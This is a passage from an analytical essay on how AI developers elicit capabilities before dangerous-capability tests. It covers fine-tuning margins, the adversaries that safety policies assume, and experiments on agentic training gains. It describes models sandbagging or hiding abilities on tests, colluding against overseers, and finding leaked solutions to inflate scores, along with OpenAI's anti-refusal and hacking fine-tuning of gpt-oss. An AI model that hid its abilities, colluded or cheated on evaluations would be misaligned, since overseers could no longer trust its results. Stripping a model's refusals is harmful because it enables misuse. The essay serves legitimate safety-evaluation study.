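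A large margin will produce false alarms, and a developer who responded to each one with expensive safeguards would soon want a smaller margin. METR advised that crossing a threshold of concern should often lead first to a pause and better tests. The margin then works as a screen, letting the developer clear models far below the threshold and spend its effort, including any fine-tuning, on those that exceed it once the margin is added. METR also saw a danger that a developer under pressure to release might design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

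### Whether an old margin fits a new model

A margin measured on GPT-4 agents might be badly wrong for a model released today. It could be too large, because developers now do much of the agentic training that GPT-4 lacked, and adding the old margin would count the gains from that training twice.

The margin could also be too small. Reinforcement learning could teach GPT-4 little about tasks it never completed, but a newer model that finishes a day-long task one time in ten already has successes to learn from, so training might raise that rate quickly. New methods can also appear between the measurement and the assessment. Reinforcement learning for reasoning became standard only after METR published its protocol, and a margin based on earlier forms of fine-tuning would not have included the resulting gains.

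Even with the same method and quality of training, the gain in points might differ between agents. If a course of training always halved an agent's failures, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would rise to 90%, a gain of 10 points, while one that succeeds 30% of the time would rise to 65%, a gain of 35. An assessor who measured the margin on the stronger agent and added it to the weaker agent's score would get 40%, below a threshold of 45%, even though training would take the weaker agent 20 points above that threshold.

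Because of these problems, evaluators should measure the margin again on recent models, at similar scores and on similar tasks, and state the fine-tuning budget. METR hoped that experiments would eventually show how scores rise with elicitation effort, so that evaluators could predict the gain for a new model. Until then, one developer or government institute could fine-tune a representative model from each generation and publish the result for others to use. That would cost far less than fine-tuning every model before every assessment.

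A safety margin would still leave some models in doubt. If the best available measurements put the gain from fine-tuning between 8 and 26 points, a model 15 points below the threshold might or might not reach it. The developer can then treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, or fine-tune it to find out more.

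## The case for deciding by who could retrain the model

A developer that decides to fine-tune a model before testing it still has to decide how much. The conditional view is that the test should match what people with access to the model could do. A customer who can only send the model messages can't retrain it, but a thief with a copy of the weights can, and the developer's own staff routinely do. On this view, a model that stays on the developer's servers needs less fine-tuning than one whose weights the developer is about to publish. OpenAI's current framework is close to this view, since it ties fine-tuning to the access an adversary is likely to have.

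Let A be the set of people and processes that could get at the model. For each member a, let gap(a) be the amount that a could add to the measured score s with its own access, data and budget. The developer treats the model as having reached the threshold T if

s + max gap(a) ≥ T,

taking the maximum over everyone in A. An evaluator who always fine-tunes is in effect assuming that A always contains a capable trainer, and one who adds the same margin to every model is replacing the maximum with a fixed number. On the conditional view the evaluator has to work out A first. People who share their methods count as one member, because each of them can use what the others find.

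### What elicitation is meant to bound

Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation in risk assessment. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or retraining it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if inputs in real use "unlock" dangerous behaviour that the test did not bring out. In both cases, the developer measures a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it can't trust.

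For a human adversary, a red team is hired to play the attacker, and it should fine-tune the model if the attacker could. Whether the limit holds then depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with the attacker's. Redwood imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try, and more skill per person. The team can't outdo the whole open-source community, but it can read whatever the community publishes, just as a terrorist could.

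This limit fails if attackers become more capable after the test. Once the weights are public, training and scaffolding methods may improve for years, and Redwood doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

When the worry is what the model might do on its own, the purpose of fine-tuning is to stop it from hiding its abilities during tests. Suppose a model can rent servers and copy itself onto them, but does badly whenever a task looks like a test. The evaluator can train it on some replication tasks and test it on others, hoping that the training stops it from holding back. This works only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

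Any of these can fail. If an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and a model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the model never trains on that task. Redwood's example is collusion, where AI systems secretly cooperate against their overseers. A scheming model would have good reason to hide this ability. A model may also detect that it did not write the demonstrations it is trained on, imitate them well, and go back to failing when it generates its own text.

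The penalty disappears if the people who demonstrate or grade the task are worse at it than the model could be. Redwood notes that agents on RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as human engineers do, so training them to copy the humans might make them worse. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the strategies that work, leaving nothing to reward. A person can often prevent this by telling the model which strategy to try.

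A model that deliberately underperformed on many tasks would probably lose the habit in ordinary training, and one that did so on only a few would have scores on those tasks that looked odd beside the rest. Redwood did not think the models of the time could manage such targeted sandbagging, so it concluded that prompting a version trained to be helpful with everything would be enough. Evaluators have to make that judgement again for each generation of models. If they can't rule out targeted sandbagging, they have a reason to fine-tune even a model that no outsider could retrain.

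### One model under five conditions

This example reuses the invented model that scores 40 against a threshold of 60, and assumes the test is for replication. The table keeps the earlier budgets and scores and adds invented figures for a customer using a fine-tuning service and for the developer's own staff.

| Condition | Who trains the model | Data and budget | Fine-tuning the test needs | Best score reachable |
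|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access only | Nobody outside the developer | No training data; a week on prompts and scaffold | Anti-refusal training | 46 |
| Public fine-tuning API | A customer, on the developer's servers | 500 successful trajectories; $10,000 | The same service, with the same limits | 50 |
| Weights stolen by a small group | The thieves | Public trajectories and other models' outputs; one month and $100,000 | Anti-refusal training, then supervised fine-tuning on that budget | 55 |
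| Open weights | Anyone | Everything the public can pool; $5 million from the richest group | Reinforcement learning on the largest plausible budget, plus a margin | 67 |
| Staff retraining the model | The developer | Private data and tools; $20 million | Whatever training the staff's strongest version has had | 75 |

Customers with only API access can send text to the model and get text back. They can still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Anti-refusal training stands in for all of these, so the evaluator doesn't have to find each one. But these customers can't train the model to add skill, so an evaluation that did so would measure abilities they couldn't give it.

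With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training. The evaluator should use the service as a customer would, with the same training methods and data checks, because these limit what a customer can teach the model. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) included such testing. If Anthropic offered a fine-tuning service for a dangerous model, or released the weights, its red team would also have to try those routes and find no practically important catastrophic misuse. Anthropic warned that this standard might be impossible to meet if customers could fine-tune without moderation.

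A group that steals the weights can use any training method it likes, though it won't have the developer's private data. The small budget in the example may be unrealistic. Google DeepMind remarks that, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft. A group that can break into a leading developer probably has more than $100,000 to spend on training, though a group with less money could get the weights if an employee leaked them or the original thief passed them on.

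Whether the evaluator should assume the richest possible thief depends on the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left state programmes that target the company specifically out of the security standard for its next level of models, on the ground that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programmes' ability to do harm. That reasoning suits weapons knowledge, which a state may already have, but it suits replication badly because a model that spreads on its own could do damage however expert the thief was.

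If a model's weights are open, a test has to assume the budget of the richest group willing to retrain it, and everyone else can build on whatever that group publishes. A serious test therefore has to resemble OpenAI's simulated attack on gpt-oss, which cost far more than basic fine-tuning. Even a test like that needs a safety margin, because people will keep training the model with methods that don't exist yet.

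The developer's staff have the best data and the most computing power, and they don't need to steal the model. They are already retraining it, so the evaluator can test the strongest version they use, and test again after each major training run, instead of simulating their retraining.

In this example, the developer could sell access to the model, and even offer the fine-tuning service, without any customer reaching 60. The same evidence would not justify publishing the weights. The developer's own staff could take the model past the threshold whether or not it was released.

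### Risks that need no attacker

The last of these conditions matters more for autonomy than for most other dangers. A model can help build a bioweapon only if somebody wants one, but it could copy itself or speed up AI research without any outsider's involvement. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that autonomous systems might cause a catastrophe without anyone intending to misuse them. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a similar view about the policy's lower threshold for AI research, where the threat models generally do not depend on anyone stealing the weights and concern AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company.

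A rule to fine-tune only models whose weights will leave the developer's control would exempt evaluations of AI research ability, where the people most able to improve the model work for its developer. The group that could retrain a leading developer's model always includes the developer's own staff. It may also include the model itself, since an agent that runs experiments could have permission to start training jobs.

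The conditional view then leads to nearly the same answer as always fine-tuning, but the developer can follow it with less work. The developer has usually trained a strong research agent for its own use and only needs to test that one. An evaluator who receives the public version, with the internal tools removed, may be testing the wrong system. Google DeepMind expects AI to accelerate research more through models integrated into workflows than through the model alone. A thief who has only the weights therefore gets less of the benefit.

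Replication can involve both an outsider and the model's own behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic thought that a model at its next safety level would be unlikely to survive in the real world by itself. But it saw a small risk that a stolen copy, held by someone malicious or careless, could survive and spread after improvements in post-training. To cover this case, an evaluator would need to fine-tune the model as the thief might, then test what it could do without help.

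### How the written policies name the adversary

Anthropic has changed its policy on this question twice. In 2023 it counted a model as dangerous if the model could do certain things immediately or after further work, including fine-tuning, that cost "less than 1% of the total training cost". One of those things was succeeding at half of a set of autonomous replication tasks. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limit would have been $10 million. The rule gave evaluators a definite number, but that number rose with the developer's costs even if no attacker had more money to spend.

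Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, along with a "buffer" meant to trigger its tests well before a model became dangerous. It replaced them with more general requirements, including one to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". It explained that specific methods may go out of date as research advances, and that nobody could yet confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

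The May 2025 version spelled out how testing should match the attacker. Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". It had to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, test versions without the safety training that might hide an ability, and consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy also required at least "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates" whoever the attacker was, so it combined METR's minimum with the conditional view.

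In a footnote, Anthropic added a margin for the chance that someone would turn the model into one that crossed a threshold, either through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or after stealing it in the months following the test. It had in mind techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. The small group of thieves in the example roughly fits that description. Anthropic admitted that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

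The weakness of this approach is that the developer chooses which adversary to assume. In the example, the developer would clear the model if it assumed the $100,000 thief but not if it assumed the $5 million group. The 2025 policy named no sum, so a reader could not tell from it which kind of adversary Anthropic would assume. A developer can partly address this by publishing the budget it assumed along with the result.

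A written rule also does little if the evaluators don't follow it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It believed there was little risk that this had seriously lowered the scores. These techniques take much less work than fine-tuning, so missing them suggests that the harder parts of elicitation need some outside check.

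Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version has no separate elicitation clause and sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish the evidence in regular risk reports. The policy still includes the adversaries, but now as people a developer's safety argument should cover. For the ability to produce known chemical or biological weapons, they are individuals and fairly small teams. For automated research, they include teams backed by leading states and employees with the greatest possible access, and the argument has to allow for stolen or modified weights.

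In one respect, this version is closer to the conditional view than the earlier ones, since it gives each danger its own list of actors. But the lists belong to recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The old minimum was modest, and a company that had already trained its model heavily as an agent would probably have met it anyway. It was also easy to check, whereas reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether an argument is strong.

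In a shorter clause, Google DeepMind writes that it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that it also assesses the systems people will probably build with the model under each threat scenario. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the company doesn't name it or set a minimum, so an evaluator could follow the wording in good faith without training the model.

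Google is more specific about its own retraining. After each round of post-training, it checks the new version's general performance and may rerun lighter forms of its dangerous-capability tests. Before releasing a later version outside the company, it decides whether the changes are large enough to require a full assessment. These checks cover part of what staff might do to a model, but Google considers a full assessment when it plans an external release, and a version that only its own researchers use could matter more for AI research.

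In 2025, METR found that seven of the twelve companies it examined had provisions on elicitation in their safety policies. Companies can rewrite these provisions when they like, as Anthropic did, but they can't do the same with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Following the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers one way to meet their legal obligations under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might also influence expectations elsewhere.

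### If access changes after the test

The main objection to the conditional view is that the developer doesn't know at the time of the test who will eventually have the model. It might test a model as an API product in January, then lose the weights to a thief in March or decide in June to publish them. In either case, the January test would have left out the most important group, the people who now have the weights and can retrain the model.

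Publishing the model is the easier case, because the developer controls the decision and can do the heavier fine-tuning first. The same applies to opening a fine-tuning service. A policy only has to require that a new test be completed before access changes.

Retesting also helps with a model that stays on the developer's servers while scaffolds and training methods improve. Redwood suggests repeating the test at intervals with the latest ones. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods was a reason for a full new assessment. If the new result is worse than expected, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop deploying a model to new customers if earlier tests turned out to have missed a dangerous ability.

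None of this works after a theft. The developer can retest its own copy and learn that the stolen one is dangerous, but it can't withdraw the stolen one. It has to allow for theft in advance, either with a larger safety margin or by testing with as much fine-tuning as a plausible thief could do. A developer that wants to allow for theft by a group with $5 million has to treat its API product much like open weights, so the conditional rule saves it almost no work.

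How much a developer should worry depends on the chance of theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a well-funded group has a 5% chance of stealing the model during its useful life, and that a stolen copy would have a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. The risk from theft is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, five times the 0.1% level that METR used for its most conservative threshold. A developer that tested only what people could do with API access would leave out all of this risk.

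The margin for theft is also harder to estimate than the margin for customers. For customers, the margin only has to cover improvements that might appear before the next test, perhaps six months away. A thief can keep the weights for years and apply training methods that don't exist yet. Better security would justify a smaller margin by making theft less likely, but the developer would need evidence that its security works, which capability tests don't provide.

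## How much agentic fine-tuning raises autonomous performance

How large a safety margin should be, and whether fine-tuning is worth paying for, depend on how much fine-tuning would improve performance. Few public experiments compare a model's scores before and after agentic fine-tuning. Most of them test programming or data science, and the gains range from zero to about 26 points.

### METR's experiment on GPT-4

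METR measured the gains of 26 and 8 points on GPT-4 agents in an experiment published in March 2024. It assembled 195 tasks, in 12 families, that it expected agents of the time to complete sometimes. The agent had to build simple web servers, repair broken ones, answer hard science questions using a browser, and keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning carried about 61% of the weight. One task, with 1% of the weight, involved machine learning, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI research. The agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had levelled off.

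METR first tested different versions of GPT-4 with the same basic scaffold. The raw model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30±6%. METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores.

METR then kept the June model and added tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model (a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings) picked the best one. This agent reached 38±6%, a gain of 8 points that was not statistically significant.

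Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent raised performance about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. METR took this as support for its advice to do basic fine-tuning before testing a model. More tentatively, it thought that a model with competent agentic training was hard to improve dramatically, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

Neither number measures how much an outsider could improve a finished agent by fine-tuning it. The 26 points cover the whole step from a text predictor to an assistant that follows instructions. The 8 points measure better scaffolding and selection, so a developer that adds them as a margin for fine-tuning is using the wrong figure. In that step, METR trained the copy of the model that rated actions but not the one that proposed them, and it listed fine-tuning on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques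 it hadn't used.

METR gave reasons why its estimates of the gains may be too high or too low. They may be too high because METR included some task families only after checking that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which favours tasks on which these agents differ. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the starting score may be too low. The estimates may be too low because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and there may be more easy improvements left in abilities that OpenAI had no reason to train.

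In its report on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, METR took a different approach and corrected mistakes in ten failed runs, four of which then succeeded. If training could remove exactly the mistakes METR corrected, it would turn about 40% of such failures into successes. A hypothetical agent that fails 60 out of 100 tasks, half of them because of such mistakes, would then raise its success rate by 12 percentage points. But the 40% estimate comes from only ten runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 12% to 74%.

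The test also involved no training. A person who corrects a run supplies the right fix at the right moment, and an agent may not learn to do that itself. The gpt-oss agents, for example, kept giving up too early despite their training. Training might also fix weaknesses that the corrections didn't address, so the 40% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what fine-tuning could do.

### Models with little training as agents

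Later experiments did train the model that acts. The ones closest to AI research concern machine-learning engineering, where the agent builds a model to make good predictions on new data. Reinforcement learning is slow here because the agent's code trains a model each time it tries something. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sped it up by generating 848 artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data points each, which cut the code's average running time from 196 seconds to 14.

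They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested them on 22 unseen competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. The table gives the number of competitions in which each version would have won a medal. The imitation column shows results after supervised fine-tuning on records of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, attempting the 60 tasks from which Zhou and colleagues derived the artificial ones.

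| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the largest model's medal rate, from 13.6% to 27.3%, but the difference is three competitions, and some of it could be luck. Imitation did not improve the two smaller models. The paper's results for imitation on the largest model are inconsistent, because its table shows five medals but its text reports no improvement over the original three.

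The gain also depended on the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues trained the models in a simple scaffold and then tested them in others. In AIDE, the largest model won three medals both before and after reinforcement learning, while in AIRA it won four before and six after.

Imitation training was more fragile. On a second benchmark of 62 tasks, using that benchmark's own scaffold, the original 30B model submitted a valid answer 71% of the time and the imitation-trained one only 18%. An evaluator who fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations, switched scaffolds and reported only the fine-tuned model's score would have understated what the model could do, so the untuned version needs testing too.

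Other small experiments show how much results depend on the details of training and scoring. In *ML-Agent* (2025), reinforcement learning without a preparatory round of supervised fine-tuning ended with an average loss of 6.2% on held-out tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got the best final result on 8 of 12 tasks, ahead of much larger prompted models. On an essay-grading task, training raised its score from 0.33 to 0.75, compared with 0.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, the trained scores are the best of 128 attempts. They fairly estimate what someone could get from the model if they could check every attempt, but they are a poor guide to how often the agent would succeed on its own.

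### Models that already work as agents

Since developers now give their models agentic training before release, the more useful experiments start from a model that can already do agentic tasks. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models with reinforcement learning on 7,500 programming tasks from public collections. The agent gets a problem description and a copy of the code, and tests check its fix. Each training run used one machine with eight GPUs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

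| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.4 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | 37.9 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 70.2 |

The two Pro rows are the better evidence, because Liu and colleagues used Verified to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Gains on Pro range from 8 to 22 points. After training, the smaller model beat the untrained larger one on all three tests, so training raised scores more than doubling the model's size did.

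The larger model gained only a little over half as much as the smaller one on Verified and the first version of Pro, but both gained more than 21 points on the second version. Two models from one family are too few to show whether margins should shrink as models improve, especially since most of the comparisons rest on a single training run.

The trainers' skill made a large difference. Liu and colleagues tried two public training recipes on a small practice set. Both reached about 70% success and then became unstable. They also cite FrogNano, a project that trained the same 4B model on existing public tasks and reached between 48.0% and 53.4% on Verified. The Arctic-SWE method reached 62.0% with a different set of public tasks, before any data cleaning.

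One team would have reported a gain of at most 6 points and the other a gain of nearly 15, though the comparison is loose because the scaffolds also differed. If an evaluator trains a model, sees a three-point improvement and concludes that the elicitation gap is small, they may only have measured the quality of their own training recipe.

Even with the good recipe, performance fell if training ran too long. The 4B model lost 8.6 points in the 200 training steps after its peak, while its average training reward barely changed.

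These models are small, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did something similar on a far larger scale with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on a large amount of code, followed by reinforcement learning in the scaffold its customers use. In that scaffold, the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 47.3% to 61.7%, slightly above GPT-5.2's 60.5%. On Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' real work, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.

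This counts against the argument that developers have already made the easy improvements. Cursor was an outside company, though a well-funded one, and it still found large improvements to make.

Some of the improvement came from fitting the model to the scaffold. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's scaffold and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. But Kimi's developer had reported 73.0% with its own setup, less than a point below Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored about 11 points above the 50.8% that Kimi's developer had reported. All the Composer scores are Cursor's own, and the before-and-after figures don't separate the effect of training on more code from that of reinforcement learning.

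The gap also kept growing after the weights were public. Cursor reports that its next version, Composer 2.5, scores 69.3% on Terminal-Bench. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, that version also started from Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's gain over the same weights rose from 14 points to 22 between two releases.

### Leading models, AI research and replication

None of these experiments compared a leading current model's scores before and after training it for AI research or replication. There is no known published test of this kind, though developers may have run some privately.

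Part of the reason is that such tests are hard to run. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research projects, reports that direct training experiments were impossible because only leading models achieve much on its tasks. Outsiders can't freely retrain the leading closed models.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains a small model to do machine-learning tasks. One task, making a small language model train faster, is AI research on a miniature scale. In one example, the trained agent rewrote part of the training algorithm so that the language model reached its target sooner. The paper's new reinforcement learning method beat an ordinary one by 85.7% on this task, and by about 19% on average across 22 machine-learning tasks, leaving out the highest and lowest results. Both agents were trained, so these figures don't measure the gain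 over the original model, but they are more evidence that a better training method can make the same starting model perform much better.

For leading models, the closest evidence comes from OpenAI's Codex line of programming models. OpenAI found GPT-5.2-Codex about as capable as GPT-5.2-Thinking at AI self-improvement. It scored the same on reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes and better on replicating research papers, and OpenAI ruled out that it had reached the "High" threshold. If GPT-5.2-Codex is a further-trained version of GPT-5.2-Thinking, as the names suggest, a good deal of extra programming training did little to improve its AI research ability.

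That would fit OpenAI's 2025 claim that incremental fine-tuning adds little to these abilities. But OpenAI was training a product for programmers, and a team that trained on tasks resembling the research tests might have gained more.

An earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, showed what OpenAI called a "modest improvement" over GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's self-improvement tests. VentureBeat reports that it beat the previous Codex model by 4 and 5 points on two programming benchmarks and by nearly 14 on a third. Successive products can differ in more than their fine-tuning, so these gains are weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone would do.

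### What prompts and scaffolds add on their own

An evaluator with limited money could spend it on the scaffold instead of fine-tuning the agent. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI research task in *AutoTrainess*. In the benchmark they used, an agent has ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do better on a given test, such as one of school mathematics or coding. Yu and colleagues gave the agent written workflows and ready-made tools for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log.

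| Agent | Command line only | With the workflows and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The weaker model gained the most. All these scores are far below the 51.1 of the official versions trained by the small models' developers. The parts of the system also depended on each other. On one small model, the full set of tools raised the score from 26.7 to 32.6, but without the training tools the score fell to 20.2, lower than with no tools at all.

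Changes much simpler than fine-tuning can have large effects. In some optimization tasks, an agent has to work out what a hidden judge scores highly by submitting attempts and seeing their scores. Agents given a large budget for this often stop with much of it unused. Telling the agent that near-perfect scores are possible, and handing the work to a fresh copy whenever the old one stops, has roughly doubled the results. Ordering the agent to keep going worked badly, because it insisted it had finished or wasted the rest of the budget. The judges in these tasks were language models with fixed preferences, so the doubling may not carry over to AI research. Still, agents stop too early often enough that evaluators should check for this before paying for training.

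Changing the scaffold can improve performance more than reinforcement learning does. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the 14B model won two medals with the AIRA scaffold and six with AIDE before reinforcement learning. Training added three medals with AIRA and one with AIDE, which suggests that the better scaffold already provided some of the benefit of training. If so, an evaluator can't estimate the gap by adding a scaffold gain from one experiment to a training gain from another.

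Leaked answers can also raise scores and look like gains from training. Liu and colleagues ran 60 attempts with a larger Qwen model in the usual setup, where the agent can look through the code's history and use the internet. In 19 of them, the agent found the official solution or the tests, or fetched the corrected code. Its success rate was 65%, and fell to 50% when they closed these routes. That 15-point difference is as large as most of the training gains, so a fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence unless someone has checked how the agent succeeded.

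### When a few points matter

Small gains matter most on long tasks, where errors compound. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then

P = pⁿ.

The table shows what happens if training raises p from 97% to 99%.

| Steps | 97% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
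| 50 | 22% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% |

The two agents are hard to tell apart on a single step, but the better one succeeds nearly three times as often over 50 steps. A test of short tasks could therefore show a gain of two points and greatly understate how much that gain matters for an agent that has to keep itself running for weeks.

The same reasoning applies to gains on whole tasks. If the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant over time, an agent that succeeds with probability q on one task succeeds with probability q⁴ on a task four times as long. The 4B model's improvement on Verified, from 47.4% to 65.0%, would then correspond to an improvement from 5% to 18% on tasks four times as long. The length of task it could complete half the time would grow by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than one doubling and smaller than the uncertainty in current estimates of the leading models'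 horizons.

Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the formula is too pessimistic about long tasks. If an agent catches a share c of its errors, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that is right on 97% of steps and catches two thirds of its mistakes does as well as one that is right on 99% of steps and catches none. Teaching an agent to check its work can therefore help as much as making it more skilful, and a prompt may sometimes be enough to get it to check.

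A difference of a few percentage points also matters when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a developer's policy had set a threshold of 60% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3% in Cursor's scaffold. Adding a margin of 8 points, the size of METR's second gain, would have given 55.3%, and the model would have been judged safe. Cursor's training then raised its score to 61.7%. A margin of 13 points would have flagged the model before that training.

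## What an attacker with open weights could achieve

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer cannot monitor the training or take the weights back. The fullest published attempt to simulate an attacker doing this is OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI judged that the fine-tuned model was still below the "High" capability level in biology and hacking. The hacking experiment is more relevant to autonomy because it tested an agent that had to use a command line over many steps.

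### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss substantially but lacked the expertise and computing power to build an equally good model from scratch.

The simulated attacker's budget was generous for a model of this size, comparable to the cost of the original training run. According to OpenAI, that run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The 1% limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy would have allowed only $42,000.

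OpenAI also used the in-house reinforcement learning methods that it uses for its reasoning models. Few attackers could have matched those methods in 2025, so in this respect the result was probably better than an attacker would have achieved.

A real attacker could do more in other respects. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking data included many cryptography puzzles but no newly discovered flaws in real software. They gave the agent simple tools and didn't try a scaffold in which one agent keeps track of the work and delegates parts of it to others.

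### Removing refusals, then training for hacking

In the first stage, anti-refusal training, OpenAI used some extra reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with slight adjustments to the training it kept its scores on general tests such as difficult science questions. Refusal training therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can retrain the model. It may not stop less skilled people either, since others have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

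The second stage trained the model in a specific dangerous skill. For hacking, OpenAI used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The training set contained 264 challenges, some at high-school or university level and others unrated. The agent had a terminal, common security-testing tools and a web browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating through the browser. It used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

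On the professional set, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but still within the original's confidence interval. It scored three percentage points below o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison.

OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must find several weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of them without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that the models had some success with hints, but its model card says that no model solved any scenario even with them.

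Wallace and colleagues then tried cheaper methods. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and separately had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four points.

They also estimated how much an attacker could gain by trying again and again. They fitted their results to the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

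where k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance. If α is lower, the attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. A hypothetical agent with a p of 20% would need seven attempts to reach a 75% chance of success with an α of 1, but 39 attempts with an α of 0.5. For gpt-oss to reach 75% on the professional challenges, the estimate was 367 attempts.

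Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-funded group might manage it when searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same applies to autonomy, where a group doing AI research in private can run a failed experiment hundreds of times if it can pay for the computing, but an agent that has to get past a bank's identity checks will have far fewer chances.

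OpenAI's main hacking score counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, so it can hide an improvement in reliability. If the model solves a challenge in 20% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 12 is 93%. Doubling its success rate to 40% would raise that chance only to 99.8%, but would matter a lot to an agent that had to succeed the first time. The score is more sensitive on very hard challenges, where a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% would raise the chance over 12 attempts from 11% to 22%. The nearly unchanged score is therefore good evidence that training brought few new challenges within the model's reach, but weaker evidence that it left the model's reliability unchanged.

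### Why the training added so little

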